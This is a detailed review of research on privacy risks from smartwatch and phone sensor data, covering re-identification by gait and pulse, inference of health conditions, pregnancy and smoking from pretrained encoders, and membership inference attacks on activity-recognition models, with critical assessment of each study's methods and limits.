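Data from a watch's pulse sensor can also identify people. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) lists seven studies of pulse and heart-sound signals, with accuracies from 55.8% to 97.4%. The list omits the number of people in each study and the time between recordings, so the accuracies are hard to compare.

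Much of this research concerns authentication, in which a watch checks whether its wearer is the owner. This is easier than identifying one person among thousands, because the watch compares the signal with only one stored profile. *Exploring Reliable PPG Authentication on Smartwatches in Daily Scenarios* (2025) recorded 32 people for five minutes in each of several postures and tested them again on each of the next four days. Its system outperformed older ones, but the researchers still describe long-term verification as a challenge.

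The outputs of a pretrained encoder might also identify people, even if a company kept only those outputs and deleted the recordings. The closest direct test concerns brain scans. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) compared several encoders, none of them trained to recognise patients. On one collection of scans, even the least revealing encoder allowed a re-identification rate above 89%. This shows that an encoder can preserve identity without anyone intending it, but the rate does not carry over to watches, because a brain's anatomy is much steadier than a person's walk. For wrist movement, *Bio-Inspired Self-Supervised Learning for Wrist-worn Accelerometer Data* (2026) names re-identification as a risk to consider before deployment, but its experiments concern activity recognition.

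### Larger pools of candidates

Koffman and colleagues measured the effect of pool size by running the same method on groups of 100 or more people. They used three minutes of walking per person, 135 seconds for training and 45 for testing. In one version, they drew the training and test seconds at random from the whole week, so the program could train and test on parts of the same walk. In the other, the test seconds came from a later day than the training seconds.

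| People in the pool | Correct, days mixed | Correct, later day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 28% |
| 500 | 50% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 11% |
| Everyone eligible (13,367 mixed; 10,770 later day) | 9.7% | 0.03% |
| Everyone eligible, best variant | 41% | 5.2% |

Accuracy falls as the pool grows, so a score from 30 people can't safely be applied to a company's millions of customers. But part of the fall came from the basic method, which trained a separate model for each person using thousands of times more examples of other people than of the target. Correcting this imbalance raised the mixed-day score for the full pool from 9.7% to 41%. When tested on a later day, the best variant identified 5.2% of people, or about 560 of 10,770, compared with about one by guessing.

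Even when the program's first guess is wrong, its ranking can narrow the search. In the later-day test, the right person was in the top 1% of the ranking about a quarter of the time, and this share was nearly the same for a pool of 100 as for the full sample. For 10,770 people, the top 1% is a shortlist of about 108. The 2018 results suggest that someone who also knew the target's age, sex and country of birth could shorten that list considerably, but neither study tested this combination.

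Identification also becomes more accurate with more walking data. When the data increased from three minutes of walking to 30, later-day accuracy among 100 people rose from 28% to 59%. Among 1,541 people, later-day accuracy with 30 minutes was 27%. A watch worn every day quickly collects that much walking. Koffman and colleagues used fairly simple statistical models and left deep learning for future work, so 5.2% is not an upper limit on accuracy.

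### Days, weeks and months apart

The table also shows that, among 100 people, moving the test to a later day in the same week cut accuracy by almost two thirds. Koffman and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in how people walk, which varies with mood, fatigue and daily routine, and to shifts in how the device sits on the wrist. Earlier research they cite found that walking speed and surface also matter.

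Their previous work tested a slightly longer gap of at least a week between recordings. With less than a minute of walking from each of 153 people, the method was right 54% of the time, although the paper's discussion gives 41% for what appears to be the same test. The mixed-day score for that group was above 90%.

There is little evidence on whether people can still be identified months after their data was first recorded. Chikwetu and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed had collected all their data in one session or at short intervals, and they warn that errors may grow as people change. One exception used electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and identified five firefighters from single heartbeats with near-perfect accuracy up to six months after training. Five people are too few to support a general claim, and the electrical shape of a person's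 heartbeat may change less over time than the way they walk. Saleheen and colleagues followed people for ten weeks, but they reported an average risk over that period, which does not show how quickly matching becomes less accurate. It is still unknown how well a walking pattern from this year would match one from five years ago, which matters for research collections that keep recordings for decades.

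### A new device or wearing position

People might be harder to identify after they replace a watch or move it to the other arm. Such changes often make activity recognition less accurate, which suggests they may well make identification less accurate too. Neither of the NHANES studies tested this, since each used one type of device in one position.

Chikwetu and colleagues found two studies that compared sensor positions on the body. In one, which measured the body's electrical resistance, identification was more accurate at the wrist (95.7%) than at the finger (77.6%). In the other, which used ECG readings, it was more accurate from one arm (98.8%) than from electrodes beside the ears (91.1%). These results do not establish whether a profile recorded at one position would match data from another.

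Researchers have matched pulse signals between different devices, but only when the signals were recorded at the same time. *PPG as a Bridge* (2026) describes a system that lets a phone unlock a ring, band, pair of glasses or earphones. The phone's camera measures the user's pulse, and the system checks that the wearable detects the same beats. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepting the right wearer and rejecting the wrong one, was 95.5% in 33 people. Because both sensors must measure the same heartbeats, the method would not help anyone link data from last year's watch to data from this year's. It could, however, let a company that receives two pulse streams at once work out that they come from the same person.

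### When the person may not be in the pool

In most of these experiments, the target is always among the candidates, so the program only has to rank them. A real attacker often doesn't know whether the target is in the dataset. The program then needs a "no match" option, and it can make a new kind of mistake by confidently naming someone when the target isn't there.

Na and colleagues arranged the data so that a quarter of the people in the test set were missing from the training set, and counted a correct "no match" as a success. Accuracy for adults was 90.5%, with the six demographic facts still included. They expected accuracy to drop substantially if fewer people appeared in both sets.

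Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, measured both kinds of error on medical ECG recordings from just over 100 people. At their preferred setting, the program wrongly matched 15.6% of outsiders to someone in the pool and missed 12.8% of the people in it. Oddly, requiring more confidence before declaring a match reduced both errors, although a stricter rule should make the program miss more people.

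If those rates are accurate, a broad search would be nearly useless. Suppose an attacker has recordings from 1,000 named people, ten of whom are in a database without names. The program would find about nine of the ten, but it would also falsely match about 154 of the other 990, so only roughly one match in eighteen would be real. An employer who already knows that a certain employee joined the study is in a much better position, because they only have to work out which record belongs to that person.

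### Where a named recording would come from

Critics of these experiments point out that matching two recordings reveals a person's name only if one of them is already labeled with it. Chikwetu and colleagues accept this. Every study in their review began with a complete list of participants, and none tried to identify a member of an unknown group from sensor data alone. Hallaj and colleagues use the term "pseudo-reidentification" for finding a pattern unique enough to single someone out without knowing who it is. They consider it very unlikely that an outsider would then identify the person, because usually only the original investigators hold the identifiers.

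Named recordings are common outside research. A watch manufacturer normally has its customers' account details as well as their data. *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* advises doctors to warn patients that manufacturers are very likely to share or sell wearable data, so a data broker or other buyer might also be able to match recordings to people. Lange and colleagues add that people publish their own recordings through fitness apps, and that attackers can steal a device, break into cloud storage or intercept a Bluetooth connection.

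A recording from a named person can help identify them in unnamed data only if it contains the right kind of detail. Recognizing people by how they walk requires many readings a second, so the daily step totals an app publishes are not enough. The company that runs the app may hold much more data than it publishes. The experiments measure how well matching works when someone has suitable named and unnamed recordings, but not how often anyone has such data or tries to use it.

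*A multimodal dataset of real world mobility activities in Parkinson's disease* made part of its data public but released the wrist recordings only to approved applicants, because the researchers considered the risk of re-identification from accelerometer data proven and participants had not consented to sharing data that could identify them.

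## Studies that infer health and private behaviour from sensor data

Attribute inference means using a person's recordings to work out facts they never disclosed. A company that already knows who owns a watch can do this without re-identifying anyone. The largest studies come from Apple and Google, whose researchers mainly want to detect illness, but their models can also estimate a wearer's age and whether they smoke, have a job or are pregnant.

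Most of these studies report an AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with a condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

### One encoder, many predictions

Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained Apple's Wearable Health Behavior Model (WBM) on data from 161,855 American volunteers with an Apple Watch and an iPhone. The encoder takes in a week at a time, as hourly values of 27 quantities such as steps, heart rate and walking speed. It learned without any health labels. Instead, the researchers gave it pairs of weeks from the same person and trained it to produce similar lists of numbers for each pair. For a batch of $N$ people, let $h_1^i$ and $h_2^i$ be the lists for person $i$'s two weeks. The main quantity that training reduces is

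$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_1^i,\,h_2^i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_1^i,\,h_2^j)/\tau}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two lists are, and $\tau$ is a constant. The fraction is the softmax probability of picking person $i$'s second week from everyone's second weeks. To do well, the encoder has to capture whatever distinguishes people and lasts from one week to the next, such as age, fitness and chronic illness.

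In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Google's SensorFM on more than a trillion minutes of data from five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users. The model takes in a day of data at a time, with 34 measurements for each minute, and learns to fill in parts that the researchers have hidden. Other encoders use much shorter stretches, such as the one in *RelCon* (2024), which turns 2.56 seconds of raw wrist acceleration into 256 numbers.

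To infer a new fact, researchers collect answers about it from a fairly small group and fit a simple model, such as logistic regression, to the unchanged encoder's output $z$:

$$\Pr(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w\cdot z)}}$$

Only the weights $w$ and the intercept $b$ have to be learned. Narayanswamy and colleagues condensed each person's encoder output to 50 numbers, which left 51 values to fit, and their hypertension test needed only 360 people. Anyone who holds the encoder outputs of millions of other customers can apply the fitted formula to all of them, including those who never said whether they had hypertension.

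Researchers can therefore keep inferring new facts about wearers long after their data were collected. *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* lists five uses for an earlier Google encoder: recognising activities, classifying mood, and detecting hypertension, anxiety and insulin resistance. Fitting the small models is also becoming automatic. Narayanswamy and colleagues had AI agents write and test more than 30,000 candidate models for 35 tasks, and the agents' models beat the simple ones on 28 of the tasks.

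Encoders reveal some health information only weakly. Apple's best AUC was 0.65 for asthma and 0.62 for taking common painkillers. SensorFM's estimates of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, had a correlation of just 0.27 with laboratory results. A fact can be inferred only if it has some connection to movement or bodily signals and somebody has collected labels for it.

Better encoders also extract more personal information from the same recordings. Narayanswamy and colleagues compared their smallest model with one about 800 times larger, trained on 1,000 times as many people. On the same test participants, the AUC for predicting whether someone had a job rose from 0.76 to 0.91, and for predicting whether they smoked from 0.71 to 0.87.

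Such models are no longer confined to large companies. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) rebuilt WBM and an earlier Google model, LSM-2, using data from 11,894 iPhone users, and published the code and weights. Training took about 3 hours of GPU time for WBM and 45 for LSM-2. Their versions may perform differently from the originals, which the companies have not released.

### Age, sex and body size

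Apple's researchers got their best results by combining WBM with an older encoder that reads raw pulse signals. The combination estimated age with an average error of 2.5 years and sex with an AUC above 0.99. A simple model that used averages and variability of the same 27 quantities had an average age error of 7.9 years. Erturk and colleagues caution that some of WBM's inputs come from formulas that already use the wearer's age and sex, so these results may be partly circular. But the pulse encoder did almost as well alone, with an average age error of 2.9 years and an AUC of 0.997 for sex.

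Google's study is a better test of whether sensor data reveals body size, because its inputs exclude weight and body-mass index (BMI), which Apple's include. Across more than 13,600 people, SensorFM's estimates were off by an average of 9.5 kilograms for weight and 3.1 points for BMI. Its average error for age was 3.9 years.

These facts are less sensitive than a diagnosis, but they help an observer infer one. Many illnesses become more common with age, and an observer can estimate the wearer's age from the sensor stream alone.

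### Smoking, work and everyday activities

Erturk and colleagues tested smoking prediction on 23,835 people, about 7% of whom said they smoked every day or some days. The combined encoders reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for a model given age, sex, BMI and summaries of the week's data. Each person had a single label, so the test shows that a model can rank people by how likely they are to smoke, but not that it can detect individual cigarettes.

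SensorFM also inferred facts that few people would expect a fitness band to reveal. Narayanswamy and colleagues tested it on volunteers from three studies lasting 15 to 70 days, and scored only people whose labels they had not used to train the small model. The table shows some of the results.

| Fact about the wearer | People tested | Share for whom it was true | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 5,950 | 80.8% | 0.91 |
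| Smokes | 1,500 | 8.1% | 0.87 |
| Takes medication for depression or anxiety | 8,034 | 11.4% | 0.82 |
| Has Medicaid, US public insurance mainly for people on low incomes | 5,940 | 12.3% | 0.81 |
| Has a disability | 5,737 | 17.2% | 0.75 |
| Scores above a depression cut-off on a questionnaire | 4,241 | 29.2% | 0.73 |

Other researchers try to recognise what someone is doing at a particular moment. *Idiobionics* (Darfoor, Pilarski and Kacsmar, 2026) examines whether an attacker could do this with data from a robotic arm prosthesis. These prostheses contain motion sensors. They may cost $100,000, so a user who discovers a privacy flaw can't easily replace one.

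In one study, researchers strapped an accelerometer to the inner forearm of 12 volunteers, just below the elbow. Each volunteer walked, jogged in place, sat and stood for 30 seconds each, in one laboratory session. The researchers adapted HarNet10, a public model pretrained on accelerometer data, to 11 volunteers and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this until each person had been left out once. On average, the model classified the activity correctly 83% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four equally common activities. Accuracy ranged from 57% for one volunteer to 96% for two others.

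The attacker in this test needed only the target's sensor stream, with no labelled data from the target. But the experiment used about 24 minutes of data in total, and the volunteers had no physical limitations that would prevent them from doing the activities safely. A prosthesis attached to a residual limb may move differently, and people do far more than four activities in ordinary life, with untidy transitions between them. Darfoor and colleagues suggest that some people may be especially easy targets, which is possible, but two minutes of data per person is too little to establish it.

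Eating, drinking and typing involve smaller movements. In *Interdisciplinary perspectives on privacy awareness in lifelogging technology development*, Wilkowska, Offermann and colleagues (2022) list eating, bathing and taking medication among the activities that wristbands, phones and cameras could recognise to support older people. The list describes designers' aims and does not measure how accurately a wristband alone can recognise these activities. Darfoor and colleagues did not test typing themselves, but they cite earlier research that used the movement of phones and watches to infer keystrokes, including PINs and passwords.

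### Sleep and mood

A person who refuses to share sleep data may reveal it through other data. WBM received no sleep records during training, but its output, combined with that of the pulse encoder, explained 60% of the variation in average weekly sleep duration among Apple Watch users and 38% of the variation in time spent in deep sleep. The reference values were the watch's own accelerometer-based estimates, so the test measures how well the encoders can reproduce those estimates rather than true sleep. It is harder to infer how well people feel they have slept. SensorFM's correlation with a questionnaire on sleep disturbance was only 0.39.

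The combined Apple encoders had an AUC of 0.80 for predicting whether someone had ever been diagnosed with depression. Of the 26,284 people tested, 39% had been diagnosed at some point. SensorFM had an AUC of 0.73 for current symptoms of depression, as reported in a questionnaire. The two results measure different things, since someone who was once diagnosed may have recovered, and someone with current symptoms may never have been diagnosed.

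Kalpande, Shirke and Lone (2026), in *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data*, used 54,717 mood reports collected over four weeks from 167 students in six countries. They classified the student's mood at each report as positive, neutral or negative, using the ten minutes of phone data around it, with an AUC of 0.74. The phone data included location, app use and nearby Bluetooth devices as well as movement, so the result doesn't show what a watch could do alone. They trained the model with federated learning, with each country as one client, but the finished model still infers a student's mood.

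### Pregnancy, heart conditions and other illnesses

Pregnancy changes both the body and daily habits, and detecting it was one of Apple's strongest results. Erturk and colleagues used data from 430 pregnancies in 385 people and a comparison group of 24,225 women under 50. The task was to classify whether a given week fell between nine months before a birth and one month after it. WBM and the pulse encoder each had an AUC of about 0.87, and combining them raised it to 0.92. The researchers pooled early and late weeks, so the score doesn't show whether a model could detect a pregnancy before the wearer has told anyone or knows about it.

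The same combination detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, with an AUC of 0.86 among 26,457 people, about 3% of whom reported ever being diagnosed with it. The model may partly have detected treatment rather than the disorder. For example, the encoders could detect the use of beta-blockers, which slow the heart, with an AUC of 0.84. This makes little difference for privacy, because evidence of treatment also reveals the illness.

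Even coarse sensor data can reveal health conditions. Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, trained an encoder called StepFM on only step counts, covering 141 million minutes. Its average AUC over 21 conditions was 0.73, with 0.85 for diabetes, 0.83 for heart failure and 0.66 for depression. Wu and colleagues call step data "inherently privacy-preserving", but their results undermine this description, because step counts reveal a good deal about a person's health even though they hide the details of their stride. Some of StepFM's accuracy may simply reflect age, and the main comparison doesn't test this because none of its seven methods used age and sex alone.

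Coarser data reveal less. When Schuetz and colleagues trained their version of LSM-2 on hourly instead of minute-by-minute values, and on a smaller group, its average advantage over a simple linear model fell from 16.6% to 4.5%.

Their study also gives the strongest reason to doubt the medical results. The linear model received each person's age, sex and BMI, along with the averages and variability of the sensor data. None of the seven more complex methods, which did not receive age, sex or BMI directly, beat it overall on medical conditions. Participants typically contributed only eight days of data and reported their own illnesses. Apple's much larger study found improvements for most conditions, but they were often small. For coronary heart disease, the AUC rose from 0.858 with the comparison model to 0.867 with the combined encoders. An observer who already knows someone's age, sex and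 weight may therefore learn little more about some illnesses from an advanced encoder.

The evidence for inferring Parkinson's disease is less direct. Wilkowska and colleagues cite research that used changes in movement and walking speed as indicators of the disease, and Xu and colleagues' freezing-of-gait tests show that motion sensors can detect one of its symptoms. Detecting a symptom is easier than finding undiagnosed patients in the general population, where people slow down or stop for many other reasons.

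### Why a high AUC can still mean mostly false alarms

An AUC measures how well a model ranks people. It doesn't give the probability that a particular person is ill, which also depends on how common the illness is.

Apple's result for heart failure shows how much this matters. The AUC was 0.889, and 0.95% of the 27,051 people tested had the condition. In a group of 10,000 similar people, 95 would have heart failure and 9,905 would not. To count the false alarms we need to know how the scores are distributed, which the AUC alone does not determine. Suppose the scores of people with and without heart failure form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

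$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. An AUC of 0.889 gives $d \approx 1.73$. If the company sets its threshold so that 10% of healthy people exceed it, 67% of people with heart failure will exceed it too. The share of flagged people who really have the condition is

$$\frac{0.0095 \times 0.67}{0.0095 \times 0.67 + 0.9905 \times 0.10} \approx 0.06$$

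So the model flags about 1,055 people, of whom 64 have heart failure. A stricter threshold makes each flag more reliable but misses more patients:

| Healthy people wrongly flagged | Patients flagged, out of 95 | False alarms | Flagged people who have heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 991 | 6% |
| 1% | 26 | 99 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 10 | 45% |

The last row depends heavily on the assumed bell curves, because it concerns only the most extreme scores. Even in that row, a flag is more likely to be wrong than right.

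Google's results show the same problem without this assumption. SensorFM predicted a cardiovascular diagnosis, which 2.3% of participants had, with an AUC of 0.71 but an F1 score of only 0.11. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of patients that a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. If SensorFM found half of the patients, about 6% of its flags would be correct.

Other information can make a flag much more convincing. Suppose a data broker has used purchase records to find a group in which 20% of people have heart failure. If the model's error rates stayed the same, 63% of the people it flagged in that group at the first threshold would have the condition. An observer may also not need certainty about any individual. Even if only 6% of flagged people have heart failure, that is more than six times the ordinary rate, which could be enough for an advertiser choosing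 whom to target.

### Detecting, predicting and averaging

Most of these models detect something that is already true, although researchers often call the results predictions. Participants in Apple's survey reported whether they had ever received a diagnosis, so a high score for "heart attack" (0.87) means that the model can recognise people who have had one, not that it can forecast who will. Erturk and colleagues state that WBM is not designed to forecast health. Schuetz and colleagues similarly warn against treating their tests as diagnosis, screening or forecasts of risk, because their labels don't record when an illness began.

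In Google's tests of ten-year cardiovascular risk, SensorFM's estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the Framingham score, a standard measure of this risk that doctors calculate from facts such as age. The model was therefore estimating the result of a formula, and the tests did not follow people for ten years to see who fell ill. A test of forecasting would take recordings from healthy people, follow them for years, and compare those who later became ill with those who did not.

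Overall scores can also hide large differences between groups. In Apple's pregnancy test, the combined encoders had an AUC of 0.93 for white participants but 0.71 for Black participants, although there were few Black participants. For heart failure, the AUC was 0.88 among people over 47 and 0.74 among those aged 33 or younger, so a company that applied the overall figure to a young customer would overestimate the model's performance. Narayanswamy and colleagues note that a model that distinguishes people across a population may not be able to follow changes within one person over time.

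### Medical value and privacy cost

A flag that is right 6% of the time can still be useful to a doctor, because it narrows 10,000 people to about 1,055, and further tests can then find the 64 in that group who are ill. Narayanswamy and colleagues propose this use, particularly for conditions that cause no symptoms until they are advanced. They emphasise that SensorFM's output should not replace a diagnosis.

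The researchers also tested whether SensorFM's inferences could improve health advice. Google's Gemini model wrote health summaries for 31 real people, and four doctors rated them without knowing what information Gemini had received. Summaries that drew on SensorFM's inferences scored higher than those based only on demographic facts and daily wearable data, and showed no significant difference in ratings from those based on actual medical measurements. With 31 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and it measured the quality of the text, not anyone's health. Similar inferences are nevertheless reaching consumers. Qureshi (2026), in *Google's Health Guardian Can Spot Unseen Health Risks*, reports that new Google features passively track insulin resistance and blood pressure from a smartwatch.

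An insurer or employer who obtained the same list of 1,055 names would probably act on it without ordering tests. Darfoor and colleagues warn that insurers could refuse customers or charge them more because of health risks inferred from activity data. In the heart-failure example, that would harm 991 people who don't have the condition and expose the 64 who do. A more accurate model would wrongly flag fewer people but expose more of those who have heart failure.

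Wearers also cannot easily give informed consent to inferences that nobody has yet thought of. The five million people whose data trained SensorFM agreed that Google could use their de-identified data to develop new health products and services. That wording covers a model for almost any condition, including ones that Google could not detect at the time.

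## Tests of whether a trained model reveals who was in its training data

Companies often share a trained activity-recognition model more widely than the recordings behind it, by installing it on phones, licensing it to partners or letting outside developers query it. A membership inference test measures how well someone who holds or queries such a model can work out whose recordings were used to train it. Researchers have run only a few of these tests on models of human movement, and most of the results could partly reflect differences between people rather than memorization of the training data.

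### How a model can give away its training data

A model usually does a little better on the examples it learned from than on new ones. The usual measure of a classifier's error is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct activity. If the model correctly gives "walking" a probability of 0.98 for a window of sensor data it trained on and 0.70 for a stranger's window, the losses are about 0.02 and 0.36. The simplest membership test classifies a window as training data if its loss is below a set threshold.

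A second model can detect subtler differences between a classifier's predictions on its training data and its predictions on new inputs. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained such a model in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. The method worked on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, and the test data included hospital discharge records.

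The second model needs training examples with known answers, but an attacker usually doesn't know who is in the target's training data. One solution is to train an imitation of the target, called a shadow model, on other data. The attacker knows which records went into the shadow model, so they can train the second model on the shadow model's behaviour and then apply it to the real target. This works only if the attacker's data resemble the target's. Presotto, Civitarese and Bettini (2022), in *Preliminary Results on Sensitive Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition*, warn that similar data are hard to get for movement, because people perform the same activity differently.

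Most membership tests check whether a single record was in the training data, but a wearer is more likely to care whether any of their data was. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) defines a test for this, in which the attacker has to distinguish a model trained on a group of people from one trained on the same group plus the target. The attacker needs only similar data from the target, such as another week from the same watch, not the exact training records.

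Suri and colleagues tested whether a model trained on handwriting from many writers reveals whose data it was trained on. Their attack reached an F1 score of 0.8 when the attacker knew for only five people whether their data had been used in training. A model trained with federated learning leaked about as much as one trained on pooled data. The attack did worse on a text dataset in which the subjects' data were nearly identical.

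### Why membership can be sensitive

If a model was trained on data from ordinary smartwatch customers, finding out that someone was in the training data reveals little more than that they own the watch. Membership matters much more when everyone in the training data shares a sensitive fact, as in Presotto and colleagues' example of a federated system for people with the same disease. Membership may also reveal which hospital a person attended.

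In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) doubt that such attacks reveal much in practice. Training data rarely cover a whole population, so a person can plausibly say that a matching record belongs to somebody else with the same known details. If the data do cover everyone, it is already known that the person is in them.

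This argument is weaker for wearables. Two people can easily share an age, a sex and a postcode, but they are very unlikely to share the 1,500 numbers in a five-second window. If everyone in the dataset has the disease, the attacker has no further attribute to infer, and Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership alone can then violate privacy. A person can still plausibly deny being in the dataset if the test often makes mistakes, so its error rates matter.

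### A test on the combined federated model

Presotto and colleagues attacked the shared model that federated training produces. They used MobiAct, a public dataset in which 60 people carried a phone in a trouser pocket while standing, walking, jogging, jumping and sitting. They used data from 15% of the people to initialize the model, then ran 30 rounds of federated training with half of the remaining people, each as one client, and left out the other half.

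The attacker in this test is the server or another client, so it can inspect the shared model's internals. For each window of sensor data, the attack model receives the shared model's confidence, the output of every layer, the loss and the gradients. It returns the probability that the window was in the training data. The attacker concludes that a person took part in training if most of that person's windows appear to have been used.

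The attack scored most windows from participants close to 1 and most windows from non-participants close to 0. It also recognised participants from recordings that the federated training had not used, but that check covered only 5% of the participants, which is one or two people.

The attack revealed membership from walking data, but on sitting data its average score was about 0.5, no better than guessing. Presotto and colleagues explain that data from a phone in a pocket look much the same for different people when they sit, but differ when they walk. They question whether the attack would still work in a much larger group, where few people would have a unique way of walking.

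The researchers acknowledge that their attack was also unrealistic, because it used labelled data that no real attacker would have. They trained it on 70% of the real participants' data, labelled as members, and 70% of the non-participants' data, labelled as non-members, instead of building a shadow model from outside data. They tested it on the remaining 30%.

The setup has another weakness, which the paper doesn't discuss. The attack model had apparently already seen labelled windows from the people in the test, so it could have learned to recognise them individually and scored well even if the shared model retained nothing about its training data. The difference between walking and sitting fits this explanation too, because walking is also what identifies people in raw recordings.

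### A test on each wearer's update

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attacker is a curious server that sees each client's model before averaging. They used five public datasets with between 8 and 36 people each, and treated each person as one client. The server chooses a target and already holds some windows known to come from that person and some known to come from others. It runs them all through the target's uploaded model and trains a classifier on the resulting activity probabilities, sorted by size.

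The attack works because a model trained on one person tends to make more confident predictions about that person's movements than about anyone else's. The difference is largest before averaging has mixed in other clients' models, so the server selects the target in the first round. The server improves its classifier each time the target uploads a new model.

In the final test, half of the windows came from the target and half from one or two other people, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the attack's accuracy after several rounds for a simple network and a more complex one, ResNet.

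| Dataset | Simple network, one other person | Simple network, two others | ResNet, one other person | ResNet, two others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI HAR | 88% | 71% | 86% | 70% |
| WISDM | 85% | 92% | 77% | 85% |
| HAR70+ | 80% | 75% | 73% | 70% |
| HARTH | 85% | 83% | 78% | 75% |
| PAMAP2 | 77% | 81% | 80% | 84% |

The paper's abstract gives only the highest figure, 92%. On UCI HAR, adding a third person reduced the attack's accuracy from 88% to 71%. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because a larger group is more likely to include people who move alike. But on WISDM and PAMAP2, adding a third person made the attack more accurate.

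Chance may explain much of this variation. Each figure appears to come from one randomly chosen target and one or two randomly chosen others, so a different draw could have given a different result. The test sets were also small. The UCI HAR percentages are consistent with about 90 windows in the two-person test and 79 in the three-person test.

Chen and colleagues tried two common defences against overfitting, where a model fits its training examples much better than new ones. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. With two other people in the test, using both defences lowered the attack's final accuracy in four of the ten cases and raised it in six. On HARTH, for example, accuracy against the simple network rose from 83% to 92%. The defences worked best in the first round on UCI HAR, where they reduced the attack's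 accuracy against ResNet to 49%, but it rose to 78% in later rounds.

These defences probably failed because the attack doesn't rely on overfitting. Chen and colleagues found that a client's model responds in much the same way to all of that client's data, whether or not it trained on them, and their test windows did not have to come from the training data. The attack therefore identifies whose movements were recorded, not whether the model trained on a particular record. The server already knows which clients took part, but it could re-identify people by using a client's model to pick out that client's recordings from a collection without names.

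*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, has since cited the 92% figure as evidence that federated activity recognition is vulnerable to membership inference. The figure does not measure membership inference, and the review itself describes the attack as matching data to a client.

The test also doesn't show whether the uploaded model helps the attacker. The server already holds labelled windows from the target, so it could train an ordinary classifier on them and ignore the model. Other researchers have used raw wrist recordings to identify one person among 23 or 30 with about 95% accuracy or higher, and this attacker only had to separate the target from one or two others. Chen and colleagues don't report how well such a classifier would do on their data.

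### A test on pretrained encoders

A pretrained encoder returns a list of numbers instead of activity probabilities, so an outsider has no loss or confidence to examine. In *Membership Inference Against Self-supervised IMU Sensing Applications*, Zhao, Wang and Wang (2025) instead make 100 altered copies of an input window and look at how the output changes. If the window contains a lot of movement, they replace a short stretch of each copy with a constant reading. If the wearer was still, they multiply each copy's acceleration values by a random factor.

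Let $d_i$ be the distance between the encoder's output for the original window and its output for the $i$-th copy, and let $\bar d$ be the average of these distances. The membership score is their standard deviation:

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

An encoder that has memorised a window should still recognise some of the altered copies but not others, so the distances should vary more. This attacker needs only to send queries. Zhao and colleagues also tested a better-informed attacker, who has unused data resembling the training data and uses it to train a small classifier on the encoder's output.

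The tests used two encoders. LIMU-BERT learns similarly to the language model BERT, and SimCLR learns to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same window. The table shows the share of members' windows that each attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members' windows. Random guessing would also identify 1%.

| Dataset | LIMU-BERT, informed attacker | LIMU-BERT, queries only | SimCLR, informed attacker | SimCLR, queries only |
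|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHAR | 7.0% | 4.5% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| MotionSense | 2.1% | 0.6% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| UCI HAR | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0.9% |

Some of these attacks clearly beat guessing, but the query-only attack barely worked on UCI HAR. The percentages count windows, not people, so 7.0% could mean that the attack finds a few windows from every member or many windows from one member. An attacker who has activity labels and a classifier built on the same training data can do better. With that information, a simple loss threshold found 20.9% of members' windows on HHAR with SimCLR.

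Developers often fine-tune an encoder by continuing to train it on data for their own task. To test whether this removes the leak, Zhao and colleagues used four models of phone to record two people standing, walking, running and cycling, then retrained varying shares of each encoder on the recordings. The attack found members of the original training data even after extensive retraining, and in some cases it found more than before.

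Training for longer or using a larger encoder had no consistent effect on leakage either. The attack was sometimes more successful after 200 passes through the training data than after 500 or 1,000, and in several tests a simple three-layer network leaked the most.

### Memory or differences between people

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the members and non-members are different people. Of the nine participants in HHAR, seven were members and two were not. If those two people move unusually, the encoder may respond differently to their windows without having memorised anybody's data. The non-members also determine the false positive rate, so a different pair could have changed the result considerably.

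The paper's loss figures suggest this is a real problem. Zhao and colleagues measured the loss of an activity classifier built on each encoder. With LIMU-BERT on HHAR, the loss was 0.002 on the training data, 0.073 on unused data with the same distribution, and 0.735 on the two non-members. Most of the gap between the training data and the non-members therefore comes from the change of people rather than from whether the encoder had trained on the data. On MotionSense, the corresponding losses were 0.001, 0.137 and 0.153, so the change of people mattered much less. The informed attacker found only 2.1% of members' windows there.

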